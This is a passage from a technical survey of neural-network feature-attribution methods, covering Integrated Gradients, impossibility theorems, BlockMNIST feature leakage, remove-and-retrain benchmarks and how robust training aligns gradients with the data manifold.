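Probabilities do not help when two models agree on real inputs but differ elsewhere. In the loan example, the original logit is 0.9 gender + 0.1 income, and the modified model adds 1000(0.4 income − tax), which is zero for every real applicant. Suppose an auditor explains the decision for a woman with an income of 0.5, who pays 0.2 in tax, using a woman with no income and no tax as the baseline. Both models give these women logits of −0.85 and −0.9, so completeness fixes the total at 0.05. The individual scores are very different:

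| Output | Model | Gender | Income | Tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | Original | 0 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 |
| Logit | Modified | 0 | 200.05 | −200 | 0.05 |
| Probability | Original | 0 | 0.0104 | 0 | 0.0104 |
| Probability | Modified | 0 | 41.54 | −41.53 | 0.0104 |

The two models assign different probabilities to inputs that break the tax rule. Each partial derivative measures the effect of slightly changing one feature alone, which breaks the rule, so the gradients of the two models' probabilities still differ.

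A different baseline would have exposed the discrimination. If the baseline is a man with the same income and tax, both models give the woman scores of (−1.8, 0, 0). When only one feature differs between two real inputs, completeness fixes that feature's score as well as the total. The auditor could therefore get the same information from the two outputs alone, without using gradients.

If the baseline is not a real input, even the total can differ. A baseline that sets only the woman's tax to zero gives a total of 0 in the original model and −200 in the modified one. Common baselines have the same problem, because a black image is not a typical photograph and an embedding of zeros usually doesn't represent any word.

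Integrated Gradients scores can change even when the gradients at every data point stay the same, because the path can pass through regions away from the data. Suppose all the data lie close to (0, 0) or (1, 1), and two models are identical near both points, so their gradients on the data are identical too. The second model can contain an extra term k(x₁ − x₂)w, where w is a smooth function that is zero near the data and averages 1 along the line between the two points. The term is zero on that line, but its derivatives there with respect to x₁ and x₂ are kw and −kw. It therefore adds k to the score of x₁ and subtracts k from the score of x₂, for any k.

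In practice, Integrated Gradients can be harder to manipulate than the plain gradient. Wang and colleagues' second network barely changed the Integrated Gradients attributions until they also retrained the original text classifier. However, Anders and colleagues did make Integrated Gradients attributions display the number 42.

### Paths that stay closer to the data

Several methods replace the straight line with a path chosen to avoid misleading gradients. *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) reports that gradients at different points on the line tend to be correlated, so misleading ones don't always cancel out in the average. Its method adapts the path to the model, avoiding regions with large gradients. *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) also uses the model's gradients, to define a measure of distance, and takes the shortest path under that measure. The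 paper adds an axiom to the usual list and proves that only this path method satisfies it.

Other methods use the data to choose the path. *Manifold Integrated Gradients* (2024) trains a generative model of images and follows the shortest path along the surface that the model has learned. *Explainability of genotype embedding models through observed cohort paths* (2026) uses a path through the genotypes of people in a study. It points out that averaging over many baselines, another common remedy, still allows each line to pass through genotype combinations that no one has.

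If the path stays on the data manifold, a modeller cannot alter the scores by changing the function at points off the manifold. However, the same total can still be divided among the features in different ways. In the loan example, every point on the line between the two women satisfies the tax rule, but the two models' income scores differ by 200. The total depends only on the slope along the path, which the data determine, whereas each feature's share also depends on the part of the gradient normal to the manifold.

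For a path that stays on the data, projecting each gradient onto the data's tangent directions before averaging would let the model's predictions determine each feature's share, although the shares would still depend on the features' units. Without this projection, the predictions don't determine the shares, even on a path through real genotypes. If two people on the path differ in several genetic variants, the model's outputs for them determine the variants' combined score but not each variant's score.

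### The impossibility theorems

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) identifies the converse problem, in which models behave differently around an input but receive the same scores. For example, suppose one model with a single input x outputs x itself, while another's output rises as 4x until x = ½ and then falls with a slope of −2. Both outputs are 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 1, so completeness gives x a score of 1 in both models. Yet increasing x slightly from 1 would raise the first model's output and lower the second's.

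Someone who sees only the score and has to say whether increasing x would raise the output can do no better than guess at random. Their answer can't depend on which model produced the score, so if they say yes with probability q, they are right about the first model with probability q and about the second with probability 1 − q.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove this more generally in terms of sensitivity, the probability of detecting a behaviour in models that have it, and specificity, the probability of ruling it out in models that lack it. For methods that are complete and linear, specificity cannot exceed 1 − sensitivity, which random guessing also achieves. The theorem covers Integrated Gradients and SHAP, which is based on Shapley values. It applies to tasks such as describing a model's behaviour near an input, finding spurious features, and recourse, which means telling someone what to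 change to get a different decision.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) prove in *Feature Attribution from First Principles* that if a method is complete and gives unused features a score of zero, then for a function of one feature, that feature's score must be the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. If the method is also linear, then in a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score is the same difference for its own function. Under these axioms, the scores therefore don't depend on how the functions behave between or around the two points.

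The theorem also requires a "moderately rich" set of possible models, so that models can behave differently near the input and compensate elsewhere. Neural networks easily meet this condition. The second model in the example, 4x − 6 max(0, x − ½), needs only two rectified linear units. Linear models do not meet it, because a feature's Integrated Gradients score divided by x_i − x_i′ equals its weight whenever the feature differs from the baseline.

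The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not apply to it. In the example, the gradients of 1 and −2 correctly distinguish how the two models respond to small changes in x. A method designed to improve on the gradient can therefore be worse than the gradient at showing how small changes in x affect the output.

The result concerns the worst case, because sensitivity and specificity are defined by the least favourable models in each group. It does not show that the scores are uninformative about typical trained networks. Integrated Gradients satisfies both completeness and linearity, so the result also does not show that the axioms contradict each other, contrary to what Sarpong and Commey's summary implies.

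### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting with a precise question and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. From a study that includes experiments on eight datasets, they conclude that repeated evaluations of this kind can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. In the example with one input, evaluating each model at x = 1.01 is enough to tell them apart.

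When the question covers a range of inputs, the number of evaluations needed depends on how rare an exception the user needs to detect. If a claim about the model fails for at least 5 per cent of the relevant inputs, a random sample of 60 has a more than 95 per cent chance of including at least one failure. This holds for any number of features, but a sample of that size can't rule out rarer exceptions.

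The user still has to decide which inputs are relevant. Suppose the woman in the loan example asks what would happen if she earned 0.1 more. The original and modified models make the same prediction only if her tax rises to match, as it would for a real applicant. Changing her income alone is the right comparison if an engineer wants to know how the model would handle incorrect tax records.

### Objections and alternatives

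*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) criticizes Bilodeau and colleagues for assuming complicated functions with many linear pieces and for offering only negative results. It proves that ordinary attributions also fail for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and then proves a positive result for attributions that score groups of features together. The criticism about complexity does not weaken the original theorem, since one bend was enough in the example above. Bilodeau and colleagues also offer more than negative results, since they recommend querying the model.

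Another response is to give up the axioms. In *Matryoshka attribution*, Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) rank the internal components of a language model by learning which ones to keep so that a user-chosen loss stays low. They argue that the theorem does not apply, and their stronger reason is that the method directly optimises the user's task, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. Their other reason, that the method learns only an ordering, would not be enough by itself, because a ranking of Integrated Gradients scores contains no more information than the scores. After a single step of training, the method's expected scores match a centred version of Integrated Gradients, so any advantage over that version must come from further training on the task.

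Taimeskhanov and Garreau argue that the usual axioms are too restrictive. They show that if a method satisfies completeness and linearity and gives unused features a score of zero, its scores equal the gradient times (x − x′) plus the score of a remainder that comes from the function's curvature. For z_A, the first term is (8, 6) and the remainder's score is (−4, 0), which add up to the Integrated Gradients result of (4, 6).

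They also bound the remainder's score, but only for methods whose scores change little when the function changes little. Integrated Gradients lacks this property. Adding 0.001 sin(10,000(x₁ − x₂)) to a function changes its output by at most 0.001. At (1, 1), with the origin as the baseline, the added term changes the score of x₁ by 10 and the score of x₂ by −10. Averaging gradients along a path doesn't always smooth out small ripples, because a ripple that varies only across the path has the same gradient at every point on it.

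Taimeskhanov and Garreau start from functions that equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside it, rather than from completeness. They assign scores to these functions and build other functions by adding them together. With two features between 0 and 1, one version scores x₁ by averaging the output over all values of x₂, and scores x₂ by averaging over all values of x₁. Small ripples in the function barely affect these scores, because the method averages outputs rather than slopes. But it also averages over unrealistic inputs. If the features are readings from two thermometers that always agree, the functions x₁ and x₂ give the same output on all the data, but at (0.8, 0.8) their scores are (0.8, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.8).

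*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that this conflict is unavoidable for rankings when features are collinear and many models fit almost equally well. In that case, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. For example, if one loan model uses income and another uses tax instead, a faithful ranking has to put a different feature first for each. The paper proposes averaging scores over many models, which makes the ranking stable but no longer separates the features within a correlated group. The average describes the collection of models, so an auditor can't use it to find out which feature a particular bank's model uses.

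### Reporting what the scores were computed from

Networks trained on the same task can have dissimilar attributions, even without tampering. *Signal or noise*, a study of electrocardiogram classifiers, compared networks that differed only in their random seed. All of them performed well, but the correlation between their attribution maps averaged only 0.52. It was 0.57 for the simple task of recognising a normal heart rhythm. The study discusses this result in terms of implementation invariance, but similar accuracy is not enough for that axiom to apply. The networks may have relied on different parts of the signal, in which case their maps should differ.

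Scores can also describe a model accurately but mislead someone who wants to learn about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists Integrated Gradients among the methods that give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose x₁ is a signal plus noise, x₂ is the noise alone, and the model recovers the signal by computing x₁ − x₂. If the signal is 1 and the noise is 3, a baseline of zero gives scores of (4, −3). The model does use x₂, but x₂ is not associated with the signal. A doctor looking for measurements related to a disease would wrongly conclude from the score that x₂ is one of them.

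Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method makes assumptions and that researchers should report them along with any heatmap or ranking. They group them under five headings: what it means for a feature to be absent, the baseline, the path, the distribution of altered inputs, and the rule for passing scores through a network. A report on Integrated Gradients should also name the output being explained, because adding the same function of the input to every logit can change a logit's scores without changing the predictions. It should give that output's values at the input and the baseline so that readers can check that the scores add up to the difference. If the output is a probability and both the input and the baseline are realistic, any model with the same predictions on the data must give the same total.

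## Images with a digit in one half and an uninformative pattern in the other

Checking whether a gradient highlights the inputs a network used requires knowing which inputs those were, and nobody knows this for photographs. Shah and colleagues (NeurIPS 2021) built images with a digit in one half and an uninformative pattern in the other, so the inputs a network would use were largely known in advance. They trained ordinary networks on these images, without manipulating the networks, and the gradients still highlighted both halves.

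### The BlockMNIST images

Each image in the dataset, called BlockMNIST, consists of two squares of 28 × 28 pixels, one above the other in random order. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1 from MNIST, which the classifier must identify. The null block contains a line drawing of a square with two diagonals, regardless of the class. The design imitates photographs, in which the object can appear in different places and the background contains edges much like the object's.

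Shah and colleagues trained a ResNet18 and a multilayer perceptron (MLP, a network of fully connected layers), each in a standard and a robust version. The networks reached 99.99 per cent accuracy on new images, and the researchers infer from this that the predictions depend only on the digit. Accuracy alone cannot establish this, because the null block is always in the half without the digit, so a network could use the block's position to locate the digit.

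In a second, more convincing check, the researchers set every pixel of the null block to zero. The predictions stayed the same on almost every image, so the networks did not need the pattern to identify the digit. However, the check compares only predicted classes, so it would miss a drop in confidence too small to change the prediction.

The gradients of the standard networks highlighted both blocks, while those of the robust networks highlighted almost only the digit, because robust training discourages a response to faint marks in the null block. Shah and colleagues roughly measured the difference by counting how many of the highest-ranked pixels fell in the null block, and the share was much larger for the standard networks. They got the same result with the digits 2 and 4, with 3 and 7, and with all ten digits.

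### The digit always on top

A network that ignores the null block can still have large gradients there. Shah and colleagues suggest that this happens because the network has learned to detect digits in both halves, since the digit can appear in either one. They call this feature leakage, meaning that the gradient on one image highlights places where the informative feature appears only in other images.

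A test of this idea used a version of the dataset in which the digit is always on top. Standard networks trained on it had gradients that highlighted the digit and suppressed the pattern below. The pattern was as visible as before, so its visibility cannot have caused the earlier result.

Convolutional networks trained with the digit on top were right only about 55 per cent of the time when the digit was at the bottom; guessing would give 50. These networks apply the same filters all over an image, so one might expect them to recognise a digit in either half, but Shah and colleagues explain that they can learn absolute positions from the edges of the image.

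In the control, the digit never appears in the lower half, so the training images do little to determine the gradient there, and a network with large gradients in that half could fit them equally well. Misleading gradients are therefore possible with both datasets, but ordinary training produced them only when digits had appeared in both positions, so that possibility alone does not explain why they arise.

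### The feature-leakage theorem

Shah and colleagues also made a mathematical version, which replaces the image with a row of d blocks of numbers. Each data point has a label y, which is 1 or −1. One block, picked at random from the first half of the row, contains the signal y·u, where u is a fixed vector of length one. Every block also contains noise with a length of at most η, so the blocks in the second half contain only noise.

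The network has one hidden layer of rectified linear units and a single output f, whose sign gives the predicted class. Lénaïc Chizat and Francis Bach showed that, in the limit of infinitely many units, if gradient descent converges, it reaches a max-margin classifier, which is a network that maximizes the smallest value of y·f over the data, given a fixed limit on the size of the weights.

The theorem states that if η is less than 1/(10d), there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient, at every data point, has the same non-zero length in every block of the first half and is zero in every block of the second half. The gradient is therefore correctly zero in the blocks that never matter, but it is no larger in the block that contains the signal than in the others where the signal might have been. The theorem does not establish whether every max-margin classifier behaves this way.

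The smallest useful example has ten blocks of one number each and no noise. Every data point then has a 1 or a −1 in one of the first five coordinates and zeros in the other nine, which makes ten possible data points. The classifier from the proof needs only two distinct hidden units. If s is the sum of the first five coordinates, its output is proportional to

max(0, 1 + s) − max(0, 1 − s)

For s between −1 and 1 this equals 2s. The network has learned to add up the five coordinates, so each has the same derivative whichever one is active. (At the data points themselves, one of the units is exactly at its bend, so the slope halves just beyond them, but it halves for all five coordinates alike.)

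A network of the same type could have kept the coordinates apart. Suppose it has a pair of units for each of the five, contributing

max(0, 3x_i − 1) − max(0, −3x_i − 1)

This is zero until |x_i| exceeds 1/3, so the gradient at a data point is nonzero only at the active coordinate. Shah and colleagues conjecture that robust training leads to this network when the permitted changes are close to 0.5. On the original data, max-margin training leads to the sum instead, because the sum has a margin of about 0.20 and this network has a margin of about 0.03. This network's margin is smaller because only one unit in ten is active at each data point.

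The experiments agreed with this analysis. Standard networks with 10,000 hidden units had equal gradients for the five coordinates, while the gradients of robust ones highlighted the active coordinate. Linear models also had equal gradients for the five, but they could not have highlighted the active coordinate, since a linear model's gradient is the same at every input. All the models classified every test point correctly.

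The theorem does not involve common logit shifts, because the network has a single output and the theorem concerns its loss gradient. This gradient is a multiple of the gradient of f, so the coordinates have the same ranking under both.

### Sums and cubes

Leakage is possible because the data do not determine the slopes. For example, the sum x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅ and the sum of cubes x₁³ + x₂³ + x₃³ + x₄³ + x₅³ give identical outputs on all ten data points, because 1³ = 1, 0³ = 0 and (−1)³ = −1. The sum has derivative 1 in all five coordinates, so it shows complete leakage. The sum of cubes has derivative 3x_i² in coordinate i, which is 3 at the active coordinate and 0 at the others, so it shows no leakage.

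Mixtures of the two functions give other gradient maps. For any number t, the function (1 − t) × sum + t × cubes also has the same outputs on the data. Its derivative is 1 + 2t at the active coordinate and 1 − t at the four inactive ones. With t = −½, the derivative is 0 at the active coordinate and 1.5 at the inactive ones, so the gradient highlights only the four places where the signal could have been but isn't.

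The ten data points are isolated from one another, as DNA sequences are, so the network's outputs at those points don't determine any part of the gradient. The gradient map a user sees depends on the training procedure, and the theorem describes which maps one such procedure tends to produce.

### Sensitivity to a digit that is not there

One can defend the gradient map as correct, because a trace of a digit in the null block would change the network's score, and the gradient measures this effect. The control experiment supports this defence, since the networks that failed to recognise a digit in the lower half had little gradient there. Shah and colleagues accept that the result seems natural in hindsight. They object that people use such maps to see which parts of an image mattered for its classification, and a viewer who sees the null block highlighted will conclude that its pattern was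 important.

The five-coordinate example makes it possible to compare sensitivity with reliance directly. Take the input with x₁ = 1 and zeros elsewhere:

| Quantity | Sum | Sum of cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 1 | 1 |
| Gradient | (1, 1, 1, 1, 1) | (3, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| Output with x₁ set to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output with x₂ set to −0.1 | 0.9 | 0.999 |
| Output with x₂ set to −1 | 0 | 0 |

Both models rely only on x₁, in the sense that deleting it removes the whole output, while deleting x₂ changes nothing because x₂ is already zero. The sum's gradient does not show this, because it is the same for x₁ and x₂.

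The last two rows show that the defence is narrower than it seems. A full-size signal for the opposite class at x₂ makes both outputs fall to zero, so the two models are equally sensitive to it, even though only the sum has a gradient there. The gradient describes the response to a very faint second signal, and an image with a very faint second digit is no more realistic than one with two complete digits. Anyone can test how a network responds to a second digit by inserting one and running the network.

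Multiplying the gradient by the input would solve the problem in this example, because the inactive coordinates are zero. Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zeros gives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) for both functions. Multiplying by the input did not help on BlockMNIST, where Shah and colleagues found that five methods all highlighted the null block when applied to standard networks: Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation (which discards negative values during the backward pass) and occlusion (which covers small patches and records the change).

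The difference may arise because the null block of a real BlockMNIST image is not empty. Suppose two of its bright pixels contribute 2 and −2 to the output. Integrated Gradients gives both pixels large scores, and covering either one changes the output, but blanking the whole block removes both contributions and leaves the output unchanged. Large scores for individual pixels are therefore consistent with the finding that the networks did not need the block.

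When the digit was always on top, these methods mostly highlighted only the digit, but layer-wise relevance propagation on the ResNet18 still highlighted the pattern.

### Removing pixels and retraining

For photographs, researchers have to estimate which pixels are informative. Deleting pixels and running the same network takes little compute, but the network has never seen images with missing pixels, so its accuracy may collapse even if the deleted pixels were uninformative. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) proposed a test called ROAR (remove and retrain), which replaces the pixels that a map ranks highest with the average colour, in both training and test images, and trains a new network from scratch. ROAR rates a map as better the further the new network's accuracy falls.

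Removing input features lowers a network's accuracy much less if the network is retrained afterwards. When Hooker and colleagues removed 90 per cent of the pixels of ImageNet photographs at random, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68 to 0.5 per cent, but a retrained one reached 63.53 per cent. They also made artificial data with 16 features, of which four were informative, and removed the features in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Accuracy fell quickly without retraining, as though the informative features were being removed first, but with retraining it stayed level until all 12 uninformative features had gone.

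On three collections of photographs, removing the pixels with the highest gradients did less damage than removing pixels at random. Integrated Gradients and guided backpropagation also did worse than chance. Squaring the gradients first made them slightly better than chance. Squaring does not change a ranking by magnitude, so the unsquared ranking presumably took account of the sign, and so its poor result is little evidence about whether large magnitudes mark relevant pixels. Two methods that combine gradients from noisy copies of the image, by averaging their squares or taking their variance, did far better than chance.

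### Comparing the top-ranked and bottom-ranked pixels

Shah and colleagues adapted ROAR to test the magnitude assumption. Their measure, DiffROAR, works as follows:

1. Train a network and rank the pixels of every image by gradient magnitude.
2. Keep only the top k per cent of pixels in each image, set the rest to zero, and train a new network on the results.
3. Do the same with the bottom k per cent.
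4. Subtract the second new network's test accuracy from the first's.

A positive value means that the highly ranked pixels carry more information about the class. A random ranking gives zero on average, and so does any ranking at k = 100, where both networks receive the whole image. Each result is an average over five runs.

| Dataset | Standard network | Result for its gradients |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | MLP | Positive at every k below 100% |
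| Fashion MNIST | MLP | No better than random at most k |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet50 | Negative for k below 40% |
| ImageNet-10 (ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes) | ResNet18 | Negative for k below 40% |

For the two ResNets, a new network learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest. The robust networks had positive values on all four datasets, and training them to resist larger changes raised those values. On SVHN, with 10 per cent of the pixels kept, the robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the standard one.

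Only some standard convolutional networks scored below zero. On CIFAR-10 with k at 20 per cent, DenseNet121 scored about −5 points, but InceptionV3 scored about 2 and VGG11 about 1. Robust versions of all three scored about 15.

Shah and colleagues also found negative values with loss gradients for the same two ResNets when k was below 30 per cent, so logit shifts cannot be the whole cause. They found that the gradients after training were at least ten times as large as those before training and uncorrelated with them, so noise left over from the random starting weights is an unlikely cause.

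It is less certain that feature leakage explains the negative values. Suppose we apply DiffROAR to the ten-coordinate data and keep one coordinate. With the cubes, the active coordinate always ranks first, so a new network trained on the top-ranked coordinate is right every time. One trained on the bottom-ranked coordinate gets only zeros and is right half the time, a difference of 50 points. With the sum, the active coordinate ranks first in only one case in five, if we break ties at random. The new network is then right 60 per cent of the time, and the difference falls to 10 points. Leakage makes the difference much smaller but not negative, so something else probably contributes to the negative values on photographs.

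### What retraining tests can miss

Hooker et al. and Shah et al. both acknowledge that the retrained network is different from the one whose gradients produced the ranking. Shah et al. assume that networks of the same design learn similar features each time. Earlier studies support this assumption, but Shah et al. call it the major limitation of their test and turned to BlockMNIST because of it. They add that the test is useless when every feature contains the same information. For example, if all the features are positive in one class and negative in the other, any ranking gives the same result.

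The shape of the removed area can also reveal an image's class. If a cat-shaped region is removed from every photograph of a cat, based on a map, a new network can learn to recognise the hole. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this problem, known as class information leakage, which is unrelated to feature leakage. ROAD, a variant of ROAR, tries to prevent it by filling the hole with values estimated from the surrounding pixels, plus some noise. Shah and colleagues repeated their CIFAR-10 test with random noise in place of zeros and found no difference, but a network may still be able to detect which pixels are noise.

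Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found a more general weakness in ROAR. Blurring a map cannot add information about the network, because it uses only the map. Yet in 76 of 81 comparisons, averaged over several runs, the blurred map got a better ROAR score than the original. Another simple filter, which spreads the highest values to their neighbours, improved the score in 74 of the 81. ROAD did not solve the problem, since the two filters improved its scores in 78 and 76 comparisons.

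They trace the effect to a bias towards blurry masks, meaning that ROAR favours maps whose highest-ranked pixels form solid areas. Removing a solid area can destroy more of an image's structure than removing scattered pixels. On bird photographs, a network retrained after half of the pixels were removed at random reached 71 per cent accuracy. When a single randomly placed rectangle of the same total area was removed instead, accuracy was 28 per cent. The rectangle would therefore score much better as an explanation under ROAR, although neither choice of pixels uses any knowledge of the network.

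The same effect could produce a negative DiffROAR value. If the pixels with the largest gradients lie close together and those with the smallest are scattered, the scattered pixels may give a new network more information about the whole image, even if the original network relied on the clustered ones. Song and colleagues did not test DiffROAR. The positive results for robust networks show that clustering does not always determine the outcome, but it does make the sign of the measure harder to interpret.

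Song and colleagues also give an example with two features in which discarding all information about the network improves the ROAR score. The label is a copy of x₁, and x₂ is an unrelated coin toss. An informative map ranks the feature that the model uses first, and half of the time this is x₂. A procedure that discards the map and always ranks x₁ first gets a better score, because removing x₁ always removes the information about the label. ROAR scores are therefore better for rankings that find the features that predict the label in the data, which need not be the features that a particular network uses.

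*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) trains a single network on images with missing patches instead of retraining for every map. The patches are chosen without regard to any map or label, so which ones are missing reveals nothing about the class. The paper then checks whether removing the patches that a map scores highly causes the largest drops in the output of the same network that produced the map. The result applies only to networks trained this way.

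### Later tests with a known answer

Some researchers have since interpreted leakage on BlockMNIST differently. In *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) treat it as a fault in the network, which they say relies on the null block for its predictions. They edit the weights of selected layers so that an image with a null block produces the same internal activations as a cleaned copy. Editing with one cleaned image lowered their leakage score from 3.597 to 2.417 and accuracy from 99.17 to 99.03 per cent. Ordinary further training on 20 cleaned images lowered the leakage score only to 2.929.

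Their evidence that the network relied on the null block is that Integrated Gradients highlights it. The blanking check by Shah and colleagues suggests that it did not, although they tested different networks. Blanking the block before and after the edit would show whether the edit changed what the network uses or only changed the map.

*Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density* (Yang, Akhtar and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper with some of the same authors, has a similar difficulty. It trains networks with a penalty on the gradient of log Σ_j exp(f_j) and reports that this reduces leakage. That gradient is the part of a logit gradient that can be changed without changing predictions. Adding the same function of the input to every logit could bring the penalty to zero, so a low penalty does not by itself show that the network relies less on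 the null block. In practice the penalty may also change the predictions, since training does not have to lower it through such a shift.

Most recent benchmarks also use artificial data, but they differ in how they define the correct explanation. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) places coloured circles, squares and triangles on crowded backgrounds from the *Where's Waldo?* books and treats the shape as the correct explanation. The test images have different backgrounds from the training images, so a network is less likely to succeed by memorising the background. The paper argues that real photographs have no correct explanation in general, because a network may rely on shortcuts that nobody anticipated.

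Even with artificial data, a network may not use the features its designers intended. *XAI-Units* (2025) therefore accepts such answers only for models built by hand, whose workings are known exactly. This matters for gradients because data and labels alone cannot determine, for example, whether a trained network has learned the sum or the cubes.

Researchers can also find the correct explanation of a prediction by experiment. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) describes a dataset of artificial birds assembled from parts such as beaks and wings. Researchers change one part at a time and record how the network's prediction changes, so the correct explanation is based on the network's own behavior. Blanking the null block of a BlockMNIST image is the same kind of experiment.

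Some benchmarks use the gradient to define the correct answer. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) generates tables with 20 features and labels them with a known scoring function. For its non-linear datasets, it defines a feature's true importance as the derivative of that function multiplied by the feature's value. A method can do well on this benchmark by estimating the derivative accurately, so the benchmark cannot test whether derivatives show what a model relied on.

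*Null importance* (2026) argues that methods disagree partly because they use different ideas of what makes a feature unimportant. On ordinary MNIST digits, it found that the gradients had vanished for correctly classified images, so the saliency maps were close to zero and did not highlight the digit, even after multiplying by the input. On BlockMNIST, by contrast, the gradient highlighted a digit that was not there.

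According to *Feature salience* (2026), attribution methods respond to visually prominent structures, whether or not those structures help with the task. A method that only finds bright objects may therefore score well on a benchmark where the correct answer is a bright object on a dull background. BlockMNIST is less open to this criticism because the strokes in its uninformative pattern are as conspicuous as the digit's.

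## Robust image classifiers, whose gradients stay closer to the data

On BlockMNIST, the gradients of robust networks highlighted the digit, while those of standard networks also highlighted the uninformative pattern. Both kinds of network were equally accurate, so the difference in their gradients must have come from the way the robust networks were trained. Bordt and colleagues found that robust training increases the part of a gradient that lies along the data manifold, and Srinivas and colleagues later proposed an explanation for this.

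### How much of an attribution lies along the manifold

Bordt and colleagues define an attribution's tangent fraction as the length of its tangent part divided by its total length. The fraction is 1 for an attribution that lies entirely along the manifold and 0 for one perpendicular to it. A random vector has a tangent fraction of about √(k/d), where k is the number of tangent directions and d is the number of input values, so only a higher value indicates a connection with the data.

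The manifold was known exactly for the generated digits (MNIST32) and an enlarged version (MNIST256). A generator with few enough internal coordinates would not have produced realistic photographs or medical scans, so those datasets consisted of real images reconstructed by an autoencoder. A sixth dataset contained handwritten letters and digits.

| Dataset | Tangent directions | Input values | Fraction expected by chance |
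|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST32 | 10 | 1,024 | 0.10 |
| MNIST256 | 10 | 65,536 | 0.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 144 | 3,072 | 0.22 |
| Chest X-rays | 7,168 | 57,344 | 0.35 |
| Retina photographs | 6,272 | 150,528 | 0.20 |

The paper gives a chance level of 0.20 for the X-rays, but the dimensions it reports imply 0.35, so the X-ray result may be less impressive than it looks.

On all six datasets, the plain gradient had a higher tangent fraction than chance but a lower one than SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input. On MNIST32, its tangent fraction averaged 0.31, compared with 0.40 for the gradient multiplied by the input.

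To find out whether people prefer attributions with larger tangent fractions, the researchers showed participants pairs of attributions without telling them what they were. In 300 comparisons on CIFAR-10, participants said 217 times that the gradient multiplied by the input (average tangent fraction 0.43) highlighted the object better, and 36 times that the plain gradient (0.27) did. In 600 comparisons between the tangent and normal parts of MNIST32 attributions, participants judged the tangent part more structured 580 times and the normal part never. When they compared two whole attributions for the same digit, they chose the one with the larger fraction 315 times and the other 143 times, although the average fractions differed little (0.38 and 0.32).

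These results are better evidence of how the maps look than of how well they explain the network's predictions. Multiplying a gradient by the image puts some of the image into the map, which helps the map highlight the object regardless of what the network used to make its prediction. The two MNIST32 questions were only about which map was more structured. Any tangent direction is a small realistic change to a digit, so even one chosen at random looks structured. Bordt and colleagues therefore treat a large tangent fraction as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

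Another of their results supports this caution. They ranked the pixels of MNIST32 by how close each pixel's direction lay to the manifold, without using any classifier. This ranking did better than every explanation method they tried in ROAR, a test that removes pixels and retrains the model. The ranking identified the informative pixels, but it could not show which of them a particular network relied on.

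Adversarial training raised the gradient's tangent fraction on every dataset tested. On MNIST32, it rose from 0.31 to 0.68. In standard training, the fraction started at chance and rose quickly, then fell as the network fitted the labels more closely, a drop that adversarial training avoided.

Bordt and colleagues also prove that perfect accuracy doesn't guarantee tangent gradients. In their construction, the data lie on a closed curve that runs parallel to the x₁ axis for half its length and at right angles to it for the rest. The label is the sign of x₁. A max-margin classifier that uses only x₁ makes no errors. Its gradient always points along x₁, so it is tangent to the curve at nearly half the data points and normal to it at nearly half.

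### Small changes on and off the manifold

Srinivas and colleagues relate the direction of the gradient to the way a network responds to noise. Let u be Gaussian noise with the same standard deviation σ in every input value, and let u_off be its normal part. They call a function f off-manifold robust if this ratio is small:

average of [f(x + u_off) − f(x)]² / average of [f(x + u) − f(x)]²

For very small noise, f(x + u) − f(x) is approximately ∇f·u, and the average of (∇f·u)² is σ²‖∇f‖², which gives the denominator. By the same argument, the numerator is σ² times the squared length of the gradient's normal part. The ratio therefore equals the normal part's share of the gradient's squared length. In the thermometer example, the normal part of the gradient (4, 3) is (0.5, −0.5), so the ratio is 0.5/25, or 0.02.

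The theorem shows that a network ignores small off-manifold changes exactly when its gradient lies along the manifold. It doesn't explain why training would produce either property. For larger changes, the result also depends on how sharply the manifold curves, because a long step at right angles to one part of it may reach another part.

If the ratio is zero, the function's values on the manifold completely determine its gradient there. A network with this property would have none of the freedom that the bank exploited. The networks of Bordt and colleagues were far from this point. The ratio is one minus the square of the tangent fraction, so their averages for MNIST32 correspond roughly to these values:

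| Gradient | Tangent fraction | Normal share of squared length |
|---|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.10 | 99% |
| Standard network | 0.31 | 90% |
| Robust network | 0.68 | 54% |

Even the robust network's gradient had a slightly larger normal part than tangent part, but the normal part is spread over 1,014 directions and the tangent part over only ten. On average, the squared slope in a tangent direction was about 87 times that in a normal direction for the robust network, and about 11 times for the standard one.

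### Why a penalty shrinks the normal part

Robust training doesn't single out off-manifold changes. A penalty on the squared length of the gradient, for instance, treats all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues point out that this penalty splits into two parts, so the training objective becomes

cross-entropy loss + λ‖tangent part‖² + λ‖normal part‖²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Shrinking the tangent part makes the output vary less from one real image to the next, which eventually makes the predictions worse. Shrinking the normal part doesn't affect the outputs on real images, so the loss does not resist it.

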